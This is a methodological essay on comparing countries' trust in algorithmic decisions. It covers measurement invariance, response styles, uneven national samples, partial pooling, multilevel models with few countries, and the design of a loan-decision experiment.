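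Even a perfect measure of personal values wouldn't by itself show that culture matters. Taras and colleagues note that values have to be shared within a group to count as culture, and that otherwise researchers are probably studying personality. If Germans who dislike uncertainty distrust algorithms, the same could be true of people who dislike uncertainty everywhere. To use this in a cultural explanation, a researcher also has to show that dislike of uncertainty is more common in some groups than in others, and that this accounts for at least some of the difference in how the groups judge algorithms.

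### What country scores can support

Country scores are suitable for claims about countries. A researcher could use them to study whether governments in countries high in power distance automate more benefit decisions or are slower to give citizens a right to appeal. Laws and government systems belong to a country, so the researcher would not be drawing conclusions about individuals from group scores. The researcher would still need data from many countries, and would need to account for wealth, shared history and the doubts about the scores themselves.

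Researchers can also legitimately use a country score in a study of individuals if their claim is about the society those individuals live in. For example, people who don't mind uncertainty might still distrust loan software if they live among people who find uncertainty threatening. To test this, researchers should include both the country score and each participant's own values in the analysis, and treat the number of countries, not the number of participants, as the sample size for the score's effect.

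Nakao and colleagues' results can support a claim about people from countries with high scores, but not one about people who avoid uncertainty.

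## Do rating scales mean the same thing in every country?

Asking people about their own values avoids the ecological fallacy, but these answers, like ratings of fairness and trust, are comparable only if people in different countries use the scale in the same way. If loan software averages 4 out of 5 for fairness in one country and 3.5 in another, people in the second country may consider it less fair. The lower score could also arise because their translation used a word for "fair" with a different meaning, because they are more reluctant to give high ratings, or because they imagined that being refused a loan would do more harm.

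### Why the same number can stand for different opinions

Translation is the most obvious problem. In English, "fair" can describe an outcome, a procedure or the person who decides. If the nearest word in another language means something closer to "lawful", a refusal that follows the bank's published rules might be rated 5 in that language and 3 in English. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) calls a distortion that affects a single question "item bias". Item bias can also arise when a question doesn't apply locally. For example, Zhang and colleagues grouped unfamiliar relatives with ordinary friends. They suggest that Chinese participants recognise this as a middle category between intimates and strangers, while Americans may judge such relatives and friends by different norms.

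People also have response styles, which are habits of answering such as agreeing with any statement, preferring the ends of the scale or avoiding them. Researchers can reduce the effect of a tendency to agree by including statements in both directions, such as "the decision was fair" and "the decision was unjust". If this tendency adds 0.6 to both of a person's answers, the errors cancel when the researcher reverses the second score and averages the two. This doesn't correct for a preference for extremes. Someone with that preference who thinks the decision was fair will agree too strongly with the first statement and disagree too strongly with the second, so both scores will be too high after the reversal.

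Another problem is that people judge themselves against those around them. A woman who likes order may say that she doesn't, because her neighbours like it even more. In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues call this the reference-group effect. Experts on culture agreed that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but questionnaires about traits and attitudes didn't show it. When Heine and colleagues changed whom participants compared themselves with, the expected differences grew. People from different cultural backgrounds also differed more if they lived in the same country, where they presumably share a standard of comparison.

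The experts, rather than the questionnaires, could be wrong about East Asians. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* describes the effect as "widely discussed yet under-examined" and tests its premise with data from two large international surveys. If the effect is real, it probably distorts measures of uncertainty avoidance and power distance more than ratings of software, because those measures ask people to describe themselves.

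Finally, the same scenario can have different stakes in different countries. Being refused a 10,000-euro loan is a nuisance where three other banks would lend the money, but much worse where the only alternative is a moneylender. Converting the sum into local currency doesn't solve this, since the same amount might be three months' wages in one country and three years' in another.

### What the answers have to share

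The usual way to describe these problems is a measurement model. For each question,

x = intercept + loading × attitude + error,

where x is a person's answer and the attitude is what the researcher wants to measure, such as trust in the software. The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer when the attitude is zero, and the error is everything else that affects the answer. If two countries have the same loading, then

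difference in average answers = difference in intercepts + loading × difference in average attitudes.

The difference in average answers therefore reflects attitudes alone only if the intercepts are equal.

A questionnaire has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing, on the same scale, in each group. Leitgöb and colleagues distinguish levels of invariance that permit different comparisons between groups.

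| Level | What is the same in every country | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which attitude | Neither relations nor averages |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Relations between variables, such as how much trust rises with uncertainty avoidance |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Averages as well |

To test for invariance, researchers first fit the model with separate loadings and intercepts for each country. They then force the loadings to be equal across countries, then the intercepts as well, and check each time whether the model fits noticeably worse. They often measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which is close to 1 when the model reproduces the pattern of answers well. Researchers usually treat a drop in CFI of more than about 0.01 as evidence against invariance.

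The test requires several questions about the same attitude. With only one, researchers cannot tell from the data whether a high rating reflects a high intercept or a favourable attitude. Many studies have this problem because they asked a single question about fairness.

Even with several questions, the test mainly detects questions that behave differently from the others. If a habit raises the answers to all of them by about the same amount, the increase looks like a more favourable attitude in the model, and the test can still pass. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) reports an example from the European Social Survey. During the pandemic, nine of 31 countries let people fill in the questionnaire themselves instead of answering an interviewer. Expressed trust in those nine countries was much lower than in the rounds before and after, probably because people give more flattering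 answers to an interviewer. Yet on the test, the countries' answers appeared slightly more comparable in that round than in the other two.

### What cancels out of the human–algorithm gap

Some of these problems disappear when the same people rate both a human and an algorithm. In this invented example, people in three countries have identical opinions but tend to use a 1-to-7 scale differently.

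| Habit of answering | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Human–algorithm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Adds 0.6 to every answer | 5.6 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Stretches answers by half, away from the midpoint of 4 | 5.5 | 4.3 | 1.2 |

Adding 0.6 to every answer makes the algorithm look more popular but leaves the gap between the human and algorithm ratings unchanged. Stretching the answers toward the ends of the scale barely changes the algorithm's rating but widens the gap by half. A researcher could easily mistake this wider gap for a stronger preference for human decisions in the third country. If people in countries high in uncertainty avoidance also tended to choose the ends of the scale, the measured gap would grow with uncertainty avoidance even if uncertainty avoidance had no effect on their opinions.

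The measurement model explains the difference. Subtracting one rating from the other removes the intercept but not the loading:

gap = loading × (attitude to human − attitude to algorithm) + difference in errors.

Comparing gaps therefore requires equal loadings but not equal intercepts. *Building Trust in Governmental and Educational Authorities in Adolescence* used the same principle to compare age groups in four European countries. In Serbia, some intercepts differed in the oldest group, so the study advises caution about comparing average trust there. But the loadings were equal after one question was dropped, which was enough to compare the effects of experimental conditions.

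Subtracting the algorithm's rating from the human's removes the effect of a country's habit of rating high or low only if the habit shifts both ratings equally. If people are too polite to criticise a loan officer but willing to criticise software, the gap will be too wide. The gap can also be too narrow because ratings can't go above the top of the scale. If the habit adds 0.6 to ratings on a 7-point scale, someone who would otherwise rate the human 7 and the algorithm 5 can raise only the algorithm's rating, to 5.6, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.4.

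Researchers can deal with stretching by counting how many participants rate the human higher than the algorithm, since stretching doesn't change which rating is higher. They could also divide each country's average gap between the two ratings by the standard deviation of its ratings, since stretching multiplies both by the same factor. But this can hide a real difference between countries if people in one actually disagree with each other more than people in the other.

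### Testing before comparing

In *Trust in artificial intelligence and AI-assisted social and civic decision-making*, Ashour, Alazmi and colleagues (2026) tested for invariance before comparing averages. They recruited 1,023 people aged 18 to 35 online in Egypt, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates between January and April 2026. They analysed answers to 34 questions about seven attitudes, including five questions about trust in AI. The table also gives the RMSEA, another measure of fit, which is close to 0 when the model fits well.

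| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure | 0.983 | 0.026 |
| Equal loadings | 0.984 | 0.025 |
| Equal intercepts | 0.982 | 0.026 |

The fit hardly changed, so Ashour and colleagues concluded that they could cautiously compare averages. A stricter test found no evidence against equal loadings (p = 0.803) but rejected equal intercepts (p = 0.012). They gave more weight to the CFI and RMSEA because the stricter test can reject a model over trivial differences when samples are large. This choice is common, but the CFI summarises all 34 questions at once, so it could miss a problem with one or two questions about trust.

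On a scale from 5 to 25, average trust in AI was 15.2 in Egypt, 14.6 in the Emirates and 15.4 in Kuwait. These differences weren't statistically significant, and country accounted for only about 0.3 per cent of the variation in trust. Kuwaitis did rate AI as more useful, with an average of 16.0 compared with 14.9 in Egypt and 14.4 in the Emirates. A tendency to agree with survey statements probably doesn't explain this, because it would also have raised Kuwaitis' average for perceived risk, which was the lowest of the three.

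This was a relatively easy test of invariance because respondents in all three countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire, most lived in cities, and nearly all used AI. Eleven experts from the three countries reviewed the wording, but nobody independently translated it back into English to check it against the English sources. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether the answers would be comparable with those of Danes or Japanese people. The questions were also about AI in general, not about a decision that software had made about the respondent.

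Comparability is harder to show across languages, and some researchers haven't yet shown it for their questions. *GAAIS-J*, a Japanese translation of a standard questionnaire on attitudes to AI, reproduced the original's structure, but a comparison across languages is still only planned. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in 24 countries, got nearly identical results when it used only questions with enough answers in every country. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't establish invariance across languages.

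### Do standard trust questions favour Western societies?

A questionnaire can also measure a kind of trust that matters more in some societies than in others. The usual survey question asks whether "most people can be trusted", and most experiments on trust involve anonymous strangers. Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, argue that both favour societies where people are used to relying on strangers. Where people rely on family and long-standing relationships, they score low on these measures even if they trust those close to them a great deal.

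Lin and Gelfand combined five international datasets, each covering at least 35 countries. Trust was somewhat higher in countries culturally similar to the United States (a correlation of 0.16), and more clearly so in individualist countries and those with effective institutions (0.37 for both). The correlation with cultural similarity also seems to depend on how the question is worded. On one index of similarity to the United States, it was 0.39 for the question about most people but −0.16 for a question about assuming that others have only the best intentions.

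These correlations don't prove that the measures are biased. People may really trust strangers more where courts punish fraud, and an unbiased measure should then show the same correlations. But the argument is another good reason to specify who the human decision-maker is, since people who distrust strangers may still trust a loan officer.

### What researchers can do when the intercepts differ

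Researchers can still use a questionnaire if one question fails. Under partial invariance, they let the faulty question's loading or intercept differ between countries and base the comparison on the other questions. Leitgöb and colleagues report a common rule that at least two questions should have equal loadings and intercepts across countries. A few studies found that this wasn't enough, but a later set of simulations found that it works under various conditions. The main difficulty is identifying the faulty questions. If one of two questions suggests that Kenyans trust the software more than Germans do and the other suggests the opposite, researchers can't tell from the answers which is right.

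Alignment automates this choice, which is useful with many countries. The method first estimates every country's loadings and intercepts separately. It then chooses the countries' average attitudes so that as many loadings and intercepts as possible are nearly equal, leaving a few large differences instead of many small ones. This works well if most questions function the same way in every country. But if a habit distorts the answers to most of the questions in a country, alignment will use those questions as the standard and treat the sound ones as faulty.

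Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions that everyone rates on the same scale as the decision being studied. For example, participants might read about a loan officer who approves his cousin despite the cousin's bad record, and about another who checks every file carefully and explains each decision. Suppose people who neither shift nor stretch their answers rate the two officers' decisions 2.0 and 5.0 for fairness. In the earlier example, people who add 0.6 would rate them 2.6 and 5.6, while people who stretch their answers would rate them 1.0 and 5.5. The stretched ratings are 4.5 apart instead of 3.0, so the researcher can tell that the answers are stretched by a factor of 1.5. Dividing the stretched gap of 1.2 by 1.5 gives the correct gap of 0.8.

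This correction assumes that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for the software, and that people in every country see the vignettes in the same way. The second assumption is risky in research on fairness. If people in one country really think favouring a cousin is less unfair, they will rate that officer higher, and the correction will treat their different idea of justice as a different way of using the scale. Vignettes are safer if they describe behaviour that people everywhere judge similarly, but researchers first have to find such behaviour.

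### How strictly to require invariance

Researchers disagree about whether a questionnaire has to pass these tests before it can be used to compare countries. Leitgöb and colleagues take a strict view, writing that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared". Bratt's example of the missing interviewers shows that this is too strong.

*The mismeasure of culture* (Kusano, Napier and Jost, 2025) argues that invariance is rarely an appropriate requirement for comparative research in psychology. Invariance tests grew out of concerns about fairness in selecting individuals, where a biased question could deny someone a job or a university place. In a talk with the same main title, Kusano argues that a measure of culture needn't be invariant if it relates to other measures at the group level as a theory predicts.

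People's habits in using rating scales can also produce the correlation a theory predicts. Suppose a theory predicts more trust in AI in poorer countries, and people there tend to choose higher numbers on any scale. Average trust scores will then fall as national income rises, even if opinions are the same everywhere. *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* argues that checking a measure against other variables already assumes that its scores are comparable. In *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues accept that a narrow use of invariance tests can mislead but, as their title suggests, don't think that expected correlations are enough to show that scores are comparable. *The mismeasure of comparability* (Sterner and Goretzko, 2026) agrees that comparisons shouldn't have to pass an invariance test first, but doubts that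 correlations with outside measures can replace such tests.

Bratt compared simple averages of trust questions with scores corrected by alignment, using data from 39 European Social Survey countries. In each round, the two had a correlation of at least 0.98 across countries, so the simple averages described the differences between countries almost as well. They described changes over time less well in a few countries, including Belgium, where the correlation for political trust was 0.79.

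Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed ratings of scientists by 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. The loadings were equal across countries but the intercepts weren't, and alignment worked for only two of the four aspects of trustworthiness. After alignment, 62 countries ranked differently than in the original study, mostly because the other two aspects were dropped. When the same two aspects were compared with and without alignment, 36 countries changed rank, usually by one place or less, though one moved 11 places.

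Both comparisons suggest that faulty questions have little effect on the broad order of countries, but neither rules out a habit that affects every question, which alignment would not remove. Such a habit could matter a lot for ratings of algorithms, where countries often differ by only a few tenths of a point. In the invented loan ratings from the earlier explanation of the intraclass correlation, country averages had a standard deviation of 0.4, so a habit of adding 0.6 points could move an average country close to the top.

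## What can be concluded when countries contribute very different numbers of people?

Even if people everywhere used a rating scale in the same way, a national average would only be as reliable as its sample. When many universities run a study together, some recruit hundreds of volunteers and others a dozen. *Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, 2025) reports a study like this in 20 countries, in enough detail to show how the uneven numbers affected the results.

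### Trust in algorithms in 20 countries

Participants read 12 short scenarios about software that uses an algorithm. Six had low stakes, such as recommending a restaurant or sorting email. The other six had high stakes, and most involved decisions about people, such as whom to hire or which patient to treat first. After each scenario, participants rated on a slider from 0 to 5 how likely they were to trust the software regularly and to recommend it to others. In the hiring scenario the researchers give as an example, the participant is the employer using the software, not the applicant.

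Some scenarios included a sentence that named the software's statistical technique and said that it predicted well. The survey randomly assigned each participant to see this explanation in either all the low-stakes scenarios or all the high-stakes ones. Participants also answered 14 questions testing their knowledge of statistics and rated their familiarity with algorithms, data and AI from 0 to 5.

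People trusted the software more when the stakes were low. The effect of statistical knowledge also depended on the stakes. When the software came with an explanation, the model predicts that someone who answered every statistics question correctly would rate it lower than someone who answered none correctly in high-stakes scenarios (by 0.60 points), but higher in low-stakes ones (by 0.62 points). Explanations made no significant difference on their own, perhaps because they were full of jargon such as "clustering learning methods". Familiarity was by far the strongest predictor, with each extra point of familiarity associated with 0.55 points more trust, although some people may just have pushed both sliders further to the right.

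Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media. They had data for 3,260 people and analysed the 1,921 who gave complete answers, including 326 from the United States, 198 from Japan and only 13 from Turkey. They didn't measure any cultural dimension or ask about human decision-makers, so their study can't show whether culture changes the human–algorithm gap. But anyone who tests that with volunteers from many countries will face the same sampling problems.

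### Significance partly follows sample size

The researchers compared each of the other 19 countries with Armenia, after adjusting for age, gender, statistical knowledge and familiarity. The table shows nine of these comparisons. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5 per cent level, and the last column gives the smallest difference that would have been significant (1.96 times the standard error).

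| | Participants | Difference from Armenia | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 198 | −0.235* | 0.120 |
| United Kingdom | 72 | −0.158* | 0.149 |
| Czech Republic | 51 | −0.147 | 0.171 |
| Cameroon | 52 | −0.142 | 0.170 |
| Vietnam | 38 | −0.140 | 0.190 |
| Australia | 32 | −0.123 | 0.200 |
| United States | 326 | −0.118* | 0.113 |
| Colombia | 24 | 0.106 | 0.225 |
| Turkey | 13 | 0.161 | 0.293 |

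Only Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States differed significantly from Armenia, but the estimated differences for the Czech Republic, Cameroon, Vietnam and Australia were all larger than the American one. The American difference was significant because the sample included so many Americans. If there had been only 38, it would have been well short of significance.

Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues point out that the three countries with significantly lower trust are all highly industrialised, but the estimates show this pattern much less clearly. Cameroon and Vietnam had lower estimated trust than the United States, while Spain and Italy were close to Armenia. After a Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons, only the result for Japan remains significant.

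The list of significant countries also depends on the reference country, Armenia, which the software probably picked because it comes first alphabetically. Brazil's estimate was 0.085 points above Armenia's. If the researchers had compared every country with Brazil instead, the Czech Republic and Cameroon would probably have differed significantly too, judging from the sample sizes and standard errors.

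An overall test, which doesn't require a reference country, shows that the 20 countries differ (p = 0.0003). But the differences are small. The highest estimate (Turkey) is 0.40 points above the lowest (Japan) on a 5-point scale, which is less than the effect of a one-point difference in familiarity.

### Three problems that uneven samples cause

Uneven samples can mislead researchers in three ways. Turkey's average is imprecise because it comes from only 13 people. The 326 Americans can dominate any result that pools all participants. And the participants in one country may be unlike those in another, for example if one university recruited students and another recruited office workers.

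Recruiting more Turks would make Turkey's average more precise, but Americans would still dominate a pooled result unless the sample sizes also became more equal. If the new Turkish participants were all students, the standard error would shrink, but the comparison with older people elsewhere would be just as misleading as before.

The standard error may already be too small. It assumes that participants from the same country are independent of each other, but people who find a survey through social media often know each other. Suppose that the 326 Americans came from ten circles of friends or classmates, and that 5 per cent of the variation among them lay between these circles (invented figures). They would then be worth about

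326 ÷ (1 + 31.6 × 0.05) = 126

independent people. People from the same country create the same clustering problem, but here nobody recorded who belonged to which circle.

### How much weight a country should get

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether trust varies with a country score such as uncertainty avoidance. If every participant counts equally, the 326 Americans together count 25 times as much as the 13 Turks. But all the Americans have the same country score, so together they provide only one data point for that relationship.

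A multilevel model (one that treats people as members of countries) handles this better. A country's average can differ from the model's prediction because the country really is unusual or because the researcher happened to sample unusual people. The variance of the average around the prediction is therefore

τ² + σ² ÷ n,

where τ² is the variance between countries that the score doesn't explain, σ² is the variance between people within a country and n is the number of participants. The model weights each country by 1 divided by this sum.

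If 6 per cent of the variance lies between countries, as in Bautista and colleagues' survey, we can set τ² to 0.06 and σ² to 0.94. Then τ² + σ²/n is 0.132 for a sample of 13 people and 0.063 for a sample of 326, so the larger sample gets about 2.1 times the weight of the smaller one. A sample of a million Americans would get only 2.2 times the weight of the sample of 13, because we can't learn whether the United States is typical of countries with its score by surveying more Americans.

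By the same formula, spreading a fixed number of participants over more countries lowers the variance of the average across countries. With about 1,921 people split equally among 20 countries, or 96 in each, the variance would be (0.06 + 0.94 ÷ 96) ÷ 20, or about 0.0035. With the same people split equally among 40 countries, it would be about 0.0020, which is 43 per cent lower.

Large samples can still dominate results about individuals. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues' main model assumes that statistical knowledge has the same effect on trust in every country. Americans make up 17 per cent of the sample, and the four largest national samples together make up 41 per cent. Suppose knowledge lowered trust by 1.0 point among Americans and had no effect anywhere else. If knowledge varied equally within each country, the model's estimate would be about −0.17, which would be wrong for all 20 countries.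 The average of the countries' separate effects would be −0.05.

Researchers can check for this by letting the effect vary between countries. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues fitted a separate model for each country and reported that the stakes, familiarity and statistical knowledge were the most important predictors in every one. That is somewhat reassuring, but a predictor can be equally important in two countries and have opposite effects.

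The right weights for an overall average depend on whom it should describe. If each country counts equally, the result describes the average country. If each country counts in proportion to its population, the result describes the average inhabitant, and India alone would carry about two fifths of the weight across these 20 countries. If each participant counts equally, the result describes the people who happened to volunteer, who are rarely the population a researcher wants to learn about. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* recommends wider samples where researchers can state a valid target population, but warns that measurement errors remain even then.

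### Partial pooling

Small samples tend to end up at the top or bottom of a ranking because chance affects them most. Turkey and Colombia, the two smallest samples in Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues' study, were the two most trusting countries. A researcher could take each average at face value, or ignore the differences and use the average of all countries. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two:

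estimate = r × country's own average + (1 − r) × average of all countries.

Here r is the reliability of the country's average, the share of its variance that reflects real differences between countries:

r = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ² ÷ n).

With the same values for τ² and σ² as before, the reliability is about 0.45 for 13 people and 0.95 for 326. Suppose the average of all countries is 2.5 and both samples average 3.1. Partial pooling gives 2.77 for the small sample and 3.07 for the large one. The small sample's estimate moves closer to the overall average because 13 people are weak evidence that their country is unusual, not because the method assumes they are less trusting.

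The pull towards the average is stronger when countries differ less. In Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues' study, the overall test of country implies that differences between countries accounted for only about 1.6 per cent of the variation in participants' average ratings, after the adjustments. By this rough calculation, the reliability would be about 0.17 for Turkey and 0.84 for the United States. Turkey would fall from first place to below Brazil, which had 59 participants.

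If the model includes a country score, it pulls each country's average towards the value predicted from that score rather than towards the overall average. Researchers should estimate the score's effect within this model. If they first pull all the averages towards the overall average and then correlate them with the score, they will usually underestimate the relation, because the first step shrinks the differences they want to explain.

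Partial pooling accounts for chance error in each country's estimate, but not for bias in who took part. Its formula gives an estimate from 326 Americans a reliability of 0.95 even if all of them are students at one university.

### Who took part

The national samples in Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues' study differed widely in age and gender. The median age was 19 in India and Indonesia but 35 or 36 in Spain and Armenia. The Vietnamese sample had 36 women and 2 men, while the Indian sample had 30 women and 82 men.

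The researchers' model adjusts for age and gender. Each additional year of age was associated with 0.006 points less trust, so the difference in median age between Spain and Indonesia would account for about 0.10 points. That is almost as large as the difference between the United States and Armenia, so the adjustment matters. But the model assumes that age has the same effect in every country. At least half of the Indonesian participants were exactly 19, so the model's estimates for Indonesians in their forties are based mainly on older people in other countries.

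Researchers who want to describe a whole population can use poststratification. They divide the sample into groups, such as men and women, and find the average answer in each. They weight each average by the group's share of the population, which they can get from a census. Suppose the Vietnamese women had rated the software at 3.0 on average and the men at 2.0. The simple average of all 38 ratings would be 2.95. Poststratification would give about 2.5, because men are about half of the population.

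That estimate is less biased if the men's average is right, but half of it depends on two men. If ratings vary equally among men and women, the reweighted sample is only as precise as a random sample of about eight people. Researchers can combine poststratification with partial pooling, so that the estimate for Vietnamese men also draws on Vietnamese women and on men in other countries. Partial pooling reduces noise, but it can hide a difference between men and women that is specific to Vietnam.

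Poststratification also can't correct for differences between people who take part and people who don't within the same group. *A causal inference framework for poststratification* explains that the sample doesn't have to represent the population on every measured variable, as long as taking part is unrelated to the answer among people who are alike on the variables used for weighting. This assumption would fail if men who like technology were more likely than other men to open a link to a survey about algorithms. Giving men more weight would then count the enthusiasts more heavily without adding any of the men who ignored the link. Researchers can't check the assumption with the survey's data, because the people who ignored the link didn't answer any questions.

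Making the samples alike isn't always right, either. *Construct validity in cross-cultural, developmental research* (Wen, Amir and colleagues, 2025) presents guidelines based on work by Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath. Under these guidelines, researchers should define how the populations differ, state exactly what quantity they want to estimate, and draw a diagram of what they think causes what.

Nigerian participants could be younger than Spanish ones because Nigeria has a younger population or because the Nigerian researchers mainly recruited students. A researcher who wants to know whether Nigerians as a whole trust software more than Spaniards do should keep the real age difference between the populations and remove only the part that comes from recruitment. One who wants to know whether a 30-year-old Nigerian trusts it more than a 30-year-old Spaniard should compare people of the same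 age. These comparisons could give different answers even with perfect data, so researchers who adjust for age by habit may make the second when they wanted the first.

### People who didn't finish

Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues excluded 41 per cent of respondents because their answers were incomplete. The survey took about 24 minutes and included a statistics test, so people who found statistics difficult or boring may have been more likely to give up.

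The results could still be sound if people who gave up would have answered much like similar people who finished. But trust itself may affect who finishes, and more so in some countries than in others, which could distort comparisons between countries. In this invented example, half the people in each country are enthusiasts who rate the software 3.0 and half are sceptics who rate it 2.0.

| | Enthusiasts who finish | Sceptics who finish | Average of those who finish |
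|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 60% | 2.50 |
| Country B | 80% | 40% | 2.67 |

Opinion is identical in both countries, as is the overall completion rate of 60 per cent. The difference of 0.17 comes entirely from which people finished, and it is larger than the difference between the United States and Armenia. Reporting how many people finished in each country is useful, but it wouldn't reveal this problem.

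A better check is to compare the early answers of people who finished with those of people who didn't. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues varied the order of the question sets, so some people may have rated the scenarios before giving up on the statistics test. A multilevel model can use a person's ratings even if some are missing. Researchers can also use each person's other answers to fill in missing statistics scores with plausible values, repeat this several times, and see how much the results vary. These methods help only if researchers can tell enough from the recorded answers about why people gave up.

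### How many countries a test needs

The number of countries limits any test of a country score, however many people take part. The table shows how strong the true correlation between a score and countries' average ratings must be for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of finding it at the 5 per cent level. The figures apply if countries are independent and their averages are measured precisely.

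| Number of countries | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.49 |
| 47 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.28 |

A correlation of 0.59 means that the score explains about 35 per cent of the variation between countries, which would be unusually strong for a single cultural dimension. With the 47 countries in Kiss and Rosa-García's data, the score would need to explain about 16 per cent. The real requirements are higher because neighbouring countries aren't independent.

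Small national samples make country averages noisy, which weakens the observed correlation, but less than one might expect. If τ² is 0.06 and σ² is 0.94 as before, a true correlation of 0.59 would appear as about 0.40 with 13 people per country. According to the table, 47 countries are enough to detect a correlation of 0.40. So 47 countries with 13 people each, or 611 people, provide about as much power as 20 countries with unlimited samples. This assumes that each group of 13 is a random sample of its country, which is much harder to get than 13 volunteers.

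The same limit applies to the human–algorithm gap, since 20 countries provide only 20 gaps to relate to a country score. Comparisons within countries avoid this limit, so Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues could estimate the effects of statistical knowledge and stakes fairly precisely.

### Can statistical corrections make up for too few countries?

Researchers disagree about how well multilevel models work with few countries. *Multilevel Modelling of Country Effects* (Bryan and Jenkins, 2016) warns that estimates of country effects are probably unreliable when there are few countries, even if large national samples make estimates of individual-level effects reliable.

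Bryan and Jenkins's presentation *Multi-level modelling of 'country effects'* describes simulations, in which researchers create artificial data with known effects and see how often a method recovers them. The artificial surveys had 1,000 people in each of 5 to 100 countries. The models underestimated some of the variances between countries even with about 20 countries, and some confidence intervals were still too narrow with about 25. They suggest a rule of thumb of at least 25 countries for ordinary ratings and 30 for yes-or-no answers.

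An influential 2013 simulation by Stegmueller gave more pessimistic results, suggesting that with fewer than 20 countries, the standard method (maximum likelihood) systematically misestimates the size of country effects and makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Stegmueller recommended Bayesian methods instead.

Elff, Heisig and colleagues (2020), in *Multilevel Analysis with Few Clusters*, showed that the apparent error in the size of the effects arose because Stegmueller had started the random number generator from the same value, 12345, for each number of countries. The same chance errors therefore recurred and looked like a pattern. The pattern disappeared when Elff and colleagues used different starting values.

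They agreed that the confidence intervals were too narrow, but found that two simple changes solved this. One is to use restricted maximum likelihood, which corrects the tendency to underestimate the variance between countries. The other is to replace the normal distribution with a t-distribution, which allows for the extra uncertainty in a small sample. Its degrees of freedom are

number of countries − number of country-level predictors − 1.

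With 20 countries and one cultural score, the test has 18 degrees of freedom. An estimate then has to be at least 2.10 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level (two-sided), compared with 1.96 under the normal distribution. With five countries, it has to be at least 3.18 standard errors from zero.

A 95 per cent confidence interval should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. The table shows how often it did so in the worst case of Elff and colleagues' simulations for ordinary ratings.

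| Method | Intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, normal distribution | 77% |
| Restricted maximum likelihood, normal distribution | 86% |
| Maximum likelihood, t-distribution | 91% |
| Restricted maximum likelihood, t-distribution | About 95% |

Elff and colleagues also reanalysed a survey of support for the European Union among 10,777 people in 14 countries. With both corrections, the intervals were almost the same as those from Stegmueller's Bayesian method.

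This explains part of the disagreement with Bryan and Jenkins, who used restricted maximum likelihood for ordinary ratings but calculated their intervals with the normal distribution. Elff and colleagues acknowledge that their own simulations were simple, and that Bryan and Jenkins's results suggest restricted maximum likelihood may still misjudge the variances in more complicated models. Estimating the human–algorithm gap requires such a model, because the gap should be allowed to vary between countries.

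Corrections stop researchers from being overconfident, usually by widening the intervals, but even perfect corrections wouldn't provide more information about countries. With five countries, a correlation has to reach 0.88 to be significant, so a study that small will miss almost any realistic effect of culture. *Estimation of country-level effects in cross-national survey research using multilevel modelling* (Damian, Meuleman and van Oorschot, 2022) reports that recommended minimums range from 15 to 50 countries, depending on how complex the model is. The right number also depends on the size of the effect a researcher hopes to find, so a rule of thumb can't replace a power calculation.

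### Results that depend on one country

With few countries, a single unusual one can create a relation that doesn't exist among the rest. These invented gaps show how.

| Country | Uncertainty avoidance score | Human–algorithm gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.5 |
| B | 40 | 0.6 |
| C | 50 | 0.5 |
| D | 60 | 0.6 |
| E | 70 | 0.5 |
| F | 100 | 1.1 |

Across all six countries, the correlation is 0.80. Without country F it is exactly zero.

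To find such cases, researchers can repeat the analysis, leaving out each country in turn. Bryan and Jenkins also recommend plotting each country's result, with its confidence interval, against the country-level variable. A reader could then see that F stands alone. Both checks would have been useful for Wilczek and colleagues' finding about uncertainty avoidance, since most of it came from comparing Poles with Czechs.

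A country's data aren't necessarily wrong if a result disappears without them. The gap in F might be large because uncertainty avoidance is so high there, or because a scandal about software was in the news that month. F provides the only evidence about countries with such high scores, so the researcher should keep it, report the results with and without it, and study more such countries if possible.

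Leaving out one country at a time can also miss the influence of a group of similar countries. If people in Denmark, Sweden and Norway share an unusual view of algorithms, dropping Denmark changes the result little because the other two remain. Researchers should therefore also leave out whole regions, although with only 20 countries, a few regions may contain most of the evidence.

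## What study would give a clear answer?

A clear answer requires an experiment in many countries that measures each participant's values and then has participants rate how fair the same decision is when a human or an algorithm makes it. The study would be expensive but not technically difficult.

Suppose that each participant imagines asking a bank for a loan worth three months' typical local pay. Within every country, the researchers randomly vary four things:

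- whether a loan officer or the bank's software decided,
- whether the bank approved or refused the loan,
- whether the bank disclosed the rules it applied,
- whether the applicant could explain their circumstances before the decision.

This gives 16 versions of the story, and each participant reads one. The sample doesn't have to be 16 times larger, because every participant contributes to all four comparisons: half read about each decision-maker, half are refused, and so on.

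### Changing only who decided

A real loan officer and real software differ in speed, accuracy and manner, so comparing them wouldn't show which difference people object to. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, changed only the label. They showed 179 Americans the same ten predictions of whether a loan applicant would repay, four of which were wrong. Some participants read that a credit analyst had made the predictions, and others that a statistical model had.

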